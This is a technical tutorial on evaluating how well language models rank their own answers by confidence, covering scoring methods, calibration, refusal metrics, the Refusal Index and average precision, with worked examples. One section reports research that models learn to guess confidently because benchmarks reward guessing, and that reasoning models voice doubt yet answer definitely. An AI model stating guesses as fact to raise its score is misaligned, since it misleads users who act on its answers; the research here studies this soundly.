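# Evaluating how well language models rank their own answers by confidence

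## What is a graded confidence score?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It answers nearly every question it is asked, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. A confidence score is a number attached to one answer, and a higher number means the answer appears more likely to be right. The score is graded if it can take many values instead of just yes or no. A graded score can put any two answers in order, whereas a model's choice to answer or decline only sorts questions into two groups.

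A hospital could use confidence scores to send low-scoring answers to a doctor, and a company could run a cheap model first and send only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. Both uses depend on good scores, so researchers test the scores on questions with known answers, checking whether the model's right answers get higher scores than its wrong ones.

Many papers use the term uncertainty scores instead. For ranking answers, an uncertainty score is a confidence score reversed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, treat confidence as a property of a particular answer and uncertainty as a property of the question, so every answer to the same question has the same uncertainty score. This is not a problem when an evaluation keeps only one answer per question, as evaluations usually do.

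### One evaluation, step by step

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) uses the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose the model answers "James Monroe". A scoring method gives this answer a number, say 0.35. Separately, a grader, which may be a person, a string-matching program or another language model, compares the answer with the reference answer, Thomas Jefferson, and marks it wrong. The scoring method must not use the reference answer, because none is available in real use. The same process is repeated for a few hundred or a few thousand questions. The next answer might be right with a score of 0.92, and the one after that wrong with a score of 0.60.

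The evaluator then has a score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, and ranks the answers by score, highest first. In the best possible ranking, every right answer is above every wrong one. Accuracy doesn't determine how good the ranking is. The ranking can be perfect even if the model gets only six questions in ten right, as long as those six come first. It can also be very bad when the model gets 95% right, if the few errors are at the top.

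Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, express the same set-up mathematically. A function gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and a grading process marks whether the response contains anything false. The system flags a response as a probable error if its score falls below a threshold τ. The parts are independent, so a researcher can compare scoring methods using the same grades, or move the threshold without changing the scores. Changing the grader changes the labels used to evaluate every method, and can affect some methods' results more than others'.

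### Where the number comes from

Some scoring methods use only the text. Others need the model's probabilities or inner workings, which many companies that sell online access to a model withhold.

The cheapest score is a by-product of writing the answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. The trouble is length. An answer of two tokens at 0.9 each comes out at 0.81, and an answer of ten such tokens at 0.35, although no single step was any less certain. The usual repair is the geometric mean,

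confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which gives 0.9 in both cases. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use this form in a comparison of 80 models. The repair works tolerably in practice, though it has little theory behind it. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, since the answer is a single letter: *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probability of the most likely option as the score.

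Someone who can see only a model's text can ask it for a percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a prompt with the words "how confident are you that your answer is correct" and a scale from 0% to 100%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead has the model pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Tao and colleagues had a second model judge how much hedging an answer contained. Several years earlier, researchers had trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write figures such as "61%" next to its answers, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

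Stated percentages have two practical problems. First, the reply has to contain a figure that a program can extract, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) rightly treats a missing figure as a separate failure from a misleading one. Second, the figures cluster together. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that nearly all the values stated by a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model were at the extremes of the scale. If two hundred answers all carry "95%", the score cannot rank them against each other.

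A third approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and score an answer by the fraction of samples that give it. If 12 of 16 samples give Jefferson, then Jefferson gets 0.75. Matta and colleagues drew 16 samples and used a language model to judge which answers were equivalent. Bouchard and Chauhan's simplest version counts only exact matches, which suits questions with one short answer but otherwise penalises answers that differ only in wording. Both methods require generating many answers to get one score.

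Semantic entropy is the best-known refinement of this idea. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to deal with answers that differ in form and agree in meaning. The method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. It then adds up the probability p(c) of each group c and computes the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads:

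SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different strings, but 0.33 if the first two are combined because they mean the same thing. The lower figure is the sensible one, because the model put 0.9 of its probability on the same city.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities, in which p(c) is the share of samples that fall in the group. Entropy is high when the model is unsure, so Bouchard and Chauhan convert it to a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. Ten samples that split nine to one have an entropy of 0.33 against a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30,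 so their confidence score is 0.86. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer every time, any score that counts agreement will be at its maximum, a limitation Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for their own score.

In another method, P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability of "(A)" as the score. Matta and colleagues divide this by the combined probability of the two options to exclude any probability on other replies. The score improved on short-answer tasks when Kadavath and colleagues first showed the model five of its own samples for comparison. In their 2022 models, it also tended to stay near 50% unless the prompt contained worked examples. P(True) resembles a stated percentage but has a finer scale. Matta and colleagues found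 that its values also cluster near the extremes, but probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.9997 still rank two answers that would tie if the model replied "99%" for both.

The last family of methods uses the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These may carry information about whether an answer is right that doesn't appear in the model's written output. A researcher records the activations on questions with known answers and trains a small classifier to predict "right" or "wrong" from them. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the model's final activations to compare with their own method. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the model itself to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with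 the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". The trained model can then score a question before it has written any answer. Classifiers of this kind need access to the model's activations and a set of graded answers, and they can be unreliable on questions unlike those in the set.

### Ranking, probability and decision

A score of 0.8 from one of these methods may not mean the same thing as a score of 0.8 from another. Whether this matters depends on how the user plans to use the score.

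Only the order of the scores matters for a ranking. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36, but the answers stay in the same order. The scores don't need to lie between 0 and 1. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) observe that raw scores work well for ordering outputs but can confuse the people who read them, and they use a separate set of graded answers to convert the raw scores into readable ones.

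If a confidence score is a probability, its value should match how often answers with that score are right, which researchers call calibration. For example, about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be right. Calibration neither guarantees a good ranking nor follows from one. Suppose a model gets 60% of its questions right and every answer scores 0.6. The scores are perfectly calibrated on those questions, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues use a constant score like this to argue that calibration is not enough. If every right answer instead scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the ranking is perfect, but the scores are badly calibrated because the answers that score 0.98 are all wrong.

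A decision is cruder than either, since it only settles whether to answer or refuse. A refusal can be a model writing "I don't know" or a system withholding an answer because its score is below a threshold. An operating point is one chosen threshold together with the answers it accepts and the refusals it causes. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how the penalty for an error can set the threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75 the loss is 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever p is at least t.

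That rule works only if the score is a reasonably accurate probability, but many real decisions do not need one. An office with enough staff to check 30% of a model's answers can check the 30% ranked lowest, whatever their scores are.

It helps to check which of these properties a paper has measured. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 papers that test scores against the correctness of answers, and found that 81 report only ranking metrics. They also point out that authors often report a ranking result as calibration.

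### Two systems, ten questions

A small invented example makes it possible to compare rankings by hand. Systems A and B answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong. Their accuracy, the share of all questions a system gets right when it answers every one, is therefore 60% in both cases. Each system also gives every answer a confidence score, with no ties. Sorted from most to least confident, the labels look like this:

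| Place in the ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| System B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The table leaves out the scores because a ranking depends only on their order. Each column is a place in the ranking, so the first-place answers for System A and System B may belong to different questions.

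System A gives its highest score to a wrong answer. Its six right answers come next, and its other three errors rank last. System B ranks three right answers first, then two errors, then three more right answers. System B would be better for someone who plans to act on only the top two or three answers, and System A for someone who plans to keep seven and discard three.

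## What does answer-or-refuse scoring miss?

Many evaluations don't rank answers by confidence. The evaluator lets the model answer or refuse, sorts the replies into right, wrong and refused, and reports a few proportions. The refusal rate is the share of all questions the model refuses. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of the model's answers that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong.

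Refusals can also be scored by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were on questions it should have refused. Recall is the share of the questions it should have refused that it did refuse. Neither is very informative alone, because a model can get perfect recall by refusing every question, or perfect precision by making a single correct refusal. Both also depend on which questions the model should have refused. Some researchers count the questions it would have answered wrongly, and others count the questions that nobody could answer as written.

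### The same report from two rankings

Suppose Systems A and B, from the ten-question example, each answer the eight questions they are most confident about and refuse the other two. Each gets six of the eight right, so both have 75% accuracy on answered questions and a 20% refusal rate. Their refusals also have the same precision and recall. Each system would have got four of the ten questions wrong and refuses two of those four, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

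The rankings behind these identical reports are quite different, and the difference appears as soon as the number of answers changes.

| Questions answered | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, accuracy on answered questions | 67% | 80% | 86% | 75% |
| System B, accuracy on answered questions | 100% | 60% | 71% | 75% |

An answer-or-refuse report gives one column of this table, a single operating point. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate for every possible number of answers.

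Answer-or-refuse scores also depend on both how well a model ranks its answers and how cautious it is. If System A refuses one more question, its accuracy on answered questions rises from 75% to 86%, even though its ranking hasn't changed. Developers can make a model more cautious by changing its instructions or by training it with methods such as R-Tuning.

Changing only the prompt can greatly improve a model's score on one standard metric while greatly lowering it on another. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Accuracy on answered questions was higher in the run with the most refusals than in the run with the fewest, by an average of 49% of its mean level. The F-score, which SimpleQA's own evaluation uses,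 fell by 54%. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answered questions and the share of all questions answered correctly.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the SimpleQA questions and got 58% of the rest right, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused only 6% and got 36% of the rest right. Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate on the questions it answered, but GPT-4.1 had the higher F-score, 0.35 to 0.15. Neither result shows which of these 2025 models was better at picking out its own errors.

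### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Evaluations that give no credit for refusing create a different problem, because they affect how developers build models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because the usual grading rewards it. A right answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right, even a birthday picked at random, scores higher on average than refusing.

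Kalai and colleagues show that when a refusal earns no more credit than a wrong answer, guessing maximizes a model's expected score, whatever the model believes about the right answer. If two models have the same knowledge, but one refuses when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will place higher on a leaderboard. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

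A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for refusing. These included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, where a model's software repairs must pass a set of tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each reply on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply that contains false statements. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but they are among the ones developers report most often.

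Kalai and colleagues propose to write a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question. The scoring is the same as in *BAS*, with a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For any t, an answer with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than refusing when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. When t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the rule is the same as ordinary grading.

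| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The paper prints the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A cost of 2 would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have one. Unlike earlier work on language models, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. They also want the penalty in the mainstream benchmarks, since a separate test of hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, will have little influence if those benchmarks still reward guessing. At least one prominent leaderboard, the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial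 Analysis (2026), now gives some weight to avoiding wrong guesses. It combines nine tests, taking 10% of the total from accuracy on a factual test called AA-Omniscience and another 5% from not guessing wrongly on it.

The proposal removes the reward for blind guessing, but a test with one stated threshold still measures performance at only one operating point. Suppose Systems A and B can each choose, with hindsight, how many of their ten questions to answer. Which system scores higher depends on the threshold t. At t = 0.5, System A does best with seven answers and earns 5 points, while System B can earn at most 4. At t = 0.75, each can earn 3. At t = 0.9, the penalty for an error is so large that System A, whose most confident answer is wrong, does best by refusing everything and scoring 0, while System B still earns 3 by answering three questions.

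Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at several thresholds to check that it adjusts its refusals to the stated t. Other scores average over all values of t. An evaluator can also use the repeated tests to rank answers, which Kalai and colleagues don't discuss. The highest threshold at which the model still answers a question is a rough confidence score for that answer. For example, if it answers at t = 0.5 and 0.75 but refuses at 0.9, the score is 0.75.

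### Refusing questions that have no answer

A model may also need to refuse because of a flaw in the question. If someone gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much their dog needs, the model can't answer without the dog's weight, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Others ask about something nobody knows, or about events after the model's training data ends. The researchers made several of the datasets themselves by deleting the context before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

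The study tested 20 models and used a small language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal, counting requests for clarification and replies that pointed out a flaw in the question as refusals. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a checked sample. Most models had high precision, so the study focused on recall, which ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set where the case description lacked key facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

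The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that refusal performance was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. For one of the two, longer working improved accuracy on answerable problems, but recall stayed level or fell. Because the comparison covered only two pairs of models, all from 2024 and early 2025, the 24% figure may not apply to other or newer reasoning models.

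It is also hard to tell what went wrong in those two models. Reasoning training might have made them worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or it might only have made them more likely to answer, and recall would fall in either case. Two other findings make the second explanation at least plausible. A prompt that described when to refuse raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. The reasoning models also often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. A graded score might have picked up some of that doubt, although counting doubts in the working as refusals also lowered precision, especially for a model trained to question itself at length.

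### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience tests models with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it refused. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

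The range from 4% to 59% is a real difference in behaviour that matters to anyone who has to act on a model's factual answers. But a model can get a low rate without much discernment, since refusing every question would give it a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also counts every refused question as one the model didn't know, although it might have answered some of them correctly.

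Artificial Analysis combines accuracy and guessing in a net score. The published figures fit the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In October, Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 52%, or about 2% of all questions, which matches its published score of 46. Each wrong answer therefore cancels one right answer, which is the Kalai penalty at t = 0.5.

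Two models can reach almost the same net score in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, gave that model 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. (These results come from the earlier question set and are not comparable with the October ones.) Working back from the published accuracy and guessing rates gives roughly these results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
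|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 77% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks more reliable when it answers, but it also answers far fewer questions. A fairer comparison would count GPT-6 Astra's roughly 24 least confident answers as refusals, so that both models answered the same number of questions. If GPT-6 Astra ranked its answers perfectly, those 24 would include all 19 of its errors, and its accuracy on the rest would be 100%, well above Gemini 4 Argon's. If its ranking were no better than chance, its accuracy would stay near 77%, well below Gemini 4 Argon's. The guessing rate doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Astra ranked its answers, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

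### Recovering a rank correlation from refusals

Pan and colleagues tried to get some of this missing information from refusals alone. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. Rank correlation compares only how each probability orders the questions. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and about 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

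The difficulty is that an evaluator normally sees one reply per question, which is either a refusal or not, and never sees the probability behind it. Pan and colleagues therefore run the test twice. In the first pass the model may answer or refuse. In the second pass they put only the refused questions to the model again, with a prompt that demands an answer. Every question then has two labels, whether the model refused it and whether the model's answer was wrong once it gave one. An invented set of 100 questions might come out like this:

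| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in the first pass | 35 | 15 |
| Answered in the first pass | 15 | 35 |

The next step is a statistical model of how the four counts arose. It gives each question two hidden values, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to be wrong. The two values follow bell curves and have a correlation ρ between them. The model refuses when the first value is above a cut-off, and errs when the second is above another. The overall refusal rate r and error rate e fix the cut-offs at Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and Φ⁻¹(1 − e), where Φ⁻¹ finds the point on the standard bell curve with a given share of the area below it. Only ρ is then unknown, and a program picks the value that makes the four observed counts most likely. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

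Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

In the invented example, refusals make up half the questions and so do errors, so both cut-offs are at zero. The expected share of questions in the top left cell is then 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Setting this to 0.35 gives ρ = 0.59 and an index of 0.57. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about 25 questions would fall in that cell and the index would be 0.

To check the method, Pan and colleagues estimated the refusal probabilities directly by asking a model each SimpleQA question 100 times. They used the share of replies that were not refusals as a confidence score and computed its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Refusal Index had a correlation of 85% with this AUROC, higher than any other refusal metric they tried, and it needs at most two replies per question instead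 of 100.

The index also depends much less on how readily a model refuses. Over the four prompts, its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean across five models, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 22% for the F-score. One small model, Gemma-3-12B, was an exception at 23%. The index also separates Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 more clearly than the standard metrics, which ranked the two in different orders. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.52 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4's refusals matched its errors more closely, and its lead in accuracy on answered questions did not come only from refusing more.

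This method makes clever use of very little data, but it does not recover the whole ranking. Systems A and B each answer eight of the ten questions, six of them correctly, and would have got the two they refused wrong. Their four counts are the same, so they get the same index. Because neither system refused a question it would have got right, the best-fitting ρ is 1 and both get a perfect score, even though System A's most confident answer is wrong. Ten questions are far too few for the method, but a thousand in the same proportions would give the same result.

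The method relies on the assumption of bell curves for everything the refusals don't show. Pan and colleagues chose this shape after comparing it with three alternatives, but a table of four counts is weak evidence about shape because only one count is free to vary once the totals are fixed. The AUROC check is also limited because both sides of the comparison measure refusals. Their agreement does not establish how well the same model's token probabilities, or the consistency of its sampled answers, would rank its answers.

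### The case for scoring refusals

A finished product usually applies one confidence threshold. A medical information service that either answers or refuses has one error rate and one refusal rate, and its performance at other thresholds does not affect its users. If the threshold is already known, an evaluation should measure performance there. For someone who will always keep seven answers out of ten, a metric that rewards System B for its three most confident answers would be a distraction.

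Some models also provide no confidence score. Pan and colleagues designed their index for this situation, where the evaluator gets only text. An evaluator can still ask for a percentage or sample many answers, but asking for a percentage adds a task that the product may never perform, and sampling multiplies the computation. Pan and colleagues also object to scores from a separately trained predictor, because a good result may reflect the predictor more than the model's own decisions to refuse. That objection is fair if the aim is to find out how the model behaves by itself, but much weaker if the operator plans to install the predictor alongside the model.

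For some questions, an answer with a confidence score would be a poor reply anyway. If someone asks for a dog's dose but forgets to give its weight, the model should ask for the weight rather than give a dose with 20% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary conversation, where it would be odd for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

These arguments support reporting refusals at the threshold a product will use. They don't justify comparing two models that refuse at very different rates, or calling a model better at recognising its errors because it refuses more. They are also little help to a developer who still has to choose the threshold and needs to know the consequences of each option. An evaluator who has a confidence score for every answer can calculate the refusal report at any threshold, so keeping the scores loses no information. But the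 scores can't be recovered from a refusal report, as the identical reports from Systems A and B show.

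## How does average precision score a ranking?

Average precision (AP) reduces a whole ranking to one number, so an evaluator doesn't need to choose a threshold. It comes from information retrieval, where a search engine should rank relevant documents near the top. To test confidence scores, researchers rank a model's answers by confidence and treat the correct answers as the relevant documents.

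### Precision and recall at each place

Suppose a system answers only the k questions it is most confident about. Precision at k, or P(k), is the share of those k answers that are right, which is accuracy on answered questions. Recall at k, or R(k), is the share of all right answers that are among those k. Both terms refer here to right answers, although they refer to refusals in the scores for answering and refusing.

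The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a documentation page for a widely used Python library, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point:

AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k − 1)] × P(k),

where the sum runs from the first place to the last and R(0) = 0. Recall rises only at a right answer, and every right answer raises it by the same amount, which is 1/6 in the ten-question example. AP is therefore the mean of the precision values at the places of the right answers. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, defines it in this second form.

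| Place | System A | P(k) where right | System B | P(k) where right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | | right | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | right | 1/2 = 0.500 | right | 2/2 = 1.000 |
| 3 | right | 2/3 = 0.667 | right | 3/3 = 1.000 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.750 | wrong | |
| 5 | right | 4/5 = 0.800 | wrong | |
| 6 | right | 5/6 = 0.833 | right | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| 7 | right | 6/7 = 0.857 | right | 5/7 = 0.714 |
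| 8 | wrong | | right | 6/8 = 0.750 |
| 9 | wrong | | wrong | |
| 10 | wrong | | wrong | |
| Sum | | 4.407 | | 5.131 |
| Sum ÷ 6 = AP | | **0.735** | | **0.855** |

The two systems have the same accuracy and the same answer-or-refuse report at eight answers, but System B has a much higher AP. Many papers multiply AP by 100, so they would report these scores as 73.5 and 85.5.

### What a confident error costs

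System A misplaces only one error. If that error were in seventh place, below all six right answers, the ranking would be perfect and AP would be 1. In first place it lowers every term in the sum. The first right answer counts for 1/2 instead of 1, the second for 2/3, and so on down to 6/7 for the last. The first of these losses is the largest and accounts for almost a third of the total. The cost shrinks quickly as the error moves down the ranking:

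| Place of System A's misplaced error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.735 | 0.818 | 0.873 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 1 |

System B ranks two wrong answers too high, but together they lower its average precision by only 0.145, while System A's one misplaced wrong answer lowers its average precision by 0.265. System B loses less because three right answers come before its wrong ones, and the precision at each of those is 1.

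Errors ranked below the last right answer don't affect AP. If System A got another hundred questions wrong and ranked those answers at the bottom, its AP would still be 0.735, but its accuracy would drop from 60% to about 5%. The same AP would then be far more impressive, because a random ranking of all its answers would score much lower.

### Why AP moves with accuracy

A perfect ranking has an AP of 1, whatever the model's accuracy. A random ranking has an AP of roughly the model's accuracy, because about the same share of answers is right above any cutoff.

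Bestgen shows that the true average is always somewhat higher than this baseline. AP uses the precision only at positions that hold a right answer, and that answer counts towards the precision, which has a large effect near the top of the ranking. With five answers, two of them right, the ten possible rankings have an average AP of 0.593, compared with a baseline of 0.40. For ten questions with six right answers, Bestgen's procedure gives 0.686, so System A's 0.735 is barely better than chance. The gap between the baseline and the true average was below 0.01 in every case Bestgen tried with at least 600 items. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) have since derived the expected value and variance of a related score that stops after the first k items.

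The worst possible ranking doesn't score zero either. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived the minimum, which occurs when every wrong answer ranks above every right one. For six right answers and four wrong ones it is 0.436. For a large set of questions with accuracy a, it approaches

1 + (1 − a) × ln(1 − a) / a,

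which is 0.17 at 30% accuracy and 0.74 at 90%. An AP of 0.75 would therefore be a strong result for a model that gets 30% of its questions right and close to the worst possible for one that gets 90% right.

This effect is large in published results. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence scores on mathematics problems. Its own method makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures how uncertain the model's token predictions are. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, this method's area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, was 95.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 65.3% on DeepScaleR's much harder ones. The model's accuracy was 86% on GSM8K and 25% on DeepScaleR. AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, was a little higher on DeepScaleR, at 85% against 81%. P(True) ranked the GSM8K answers worse than chance, with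 an AUROC of 42%, but its area under the precision-recall curve was still 82%.

A common-sense repair is to measure how far AP has moved from the random baseline towards a perfect score:

rescaled AP = (AP − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

A random ranking then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. System A gets 0.34 and System B gets 0.64. Boyd and colleagues prefer to subtract the minimum instead of the accuracy, so that the worst ranking always scores 0.

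An invented scoring method shows how well each repair works. Suppose the method always puts half of the right answers above everything else and mixes the other half randomly with the wrong answers. Its AUROC is 0.75 at any accuracy. On a large set of questions, the other scores are:

| Accuracy | AP | Rescaled from random | Rescaled from worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
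| 30% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Rescaling from the random baseline removes most, but not all, of the effect of accuracy in this example. The same seems to be true of the *TokUR* results, where the rescaled scores are 0.69 on GSM8K and 0.54 on DeepScaleR, which still puts the two datasets in the opposite order from AUROC. Rescaling from the worst case works less well here, and it also gives a random ranking a score of 0.61 at 90% accuracy and 0.16 at 30%.

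Boyd and colleagues object to the random baseline because the rescaled score can be negative and because its lowest possible value depends on accuracy. A negative score seems useful for evaluating confidence, since it shows that the ranking is worse than chance. The second objection matters more when someone averages results over several datasets, because one bad ranking can count for much more on an easy dataset than on a hard one. Rescaling also magnifies small differences at high accuracy. For a model that gets 97% of its questions right, a change of 0.003 in AP becomes a change of 0.1 in the rescaled score.

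This affects comparisons between models, between datasets, and between training methods that change a model's answers. It doesn't affect a comparison of several scoring methods on the same answers, because the accuracy is then the same for every method and rescaling doesn't change the order of the methods.

### Ranking the errors instead

An evaluator can also reverse the ranking and treat the wrong answers as the ones to find. Precision is then the share of wrong answers among the k least confident, and a random ranking has an average precision of about the error rate.

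For System A, the four errors are in places 1, 2, 3 and 10 of the reversed ranking. The precision values are 1, 1, 1 and 4/10, so AP is 0.850. For System B, the errors are in places 1, 2, 6 and 7, with precision values of 1, 1, 3/6 and 4/7, so AP is 0.768. System A has the higher AP for errors, even though System B had the higher AP for right answers. System A's confident mistake comes last in the reversed ranking, where it lowers only one of the four precision values.

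Which version to use depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone who plans to act on the most confident answers should count right answers as positive, and someone who sends the least confident answers to a human checker should count errors. If a model gets 95% of its questions right, a random ranking scores only five points below a perfect one on AP for right answers, but 95 points below on AP for errors. However, the random ranking's AP for errors falls as a model gets more accurate, so a more accurate model can look worse at detecting its own mistakes.

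### Tied scores and straight lines

The calculation so far assumes that no two answers have the same score, but answers often tie when a model writes its scores as text. *ReFIne* (2025) trains models to state a confidence out of ten, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) has them write only "sure" or "unsure".

Suppose Systems A and B each state 95% for their top five answers and 80% for the other five. The standard formula treats each tied group as a single step and uses the precision at the end of the group. System A has four right answers in the first group and two in the second, so its AP is

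(4/6) × (4/5) + (2/6) × (6/10) = 0.733.

System B has three right answers in each group, so its AP is 0.600, which equals its accuracy. Rounding the scores has put System A ahead, because System B's advantage came from ranking three right answers first, and the rounded scores no longer separate those answers from the two errors below them.

Some software ignores ties and keeps tied answers in the order the file lists them. System B's average precision could then be anywhere from 0.515 to 0.855, depending on that order.

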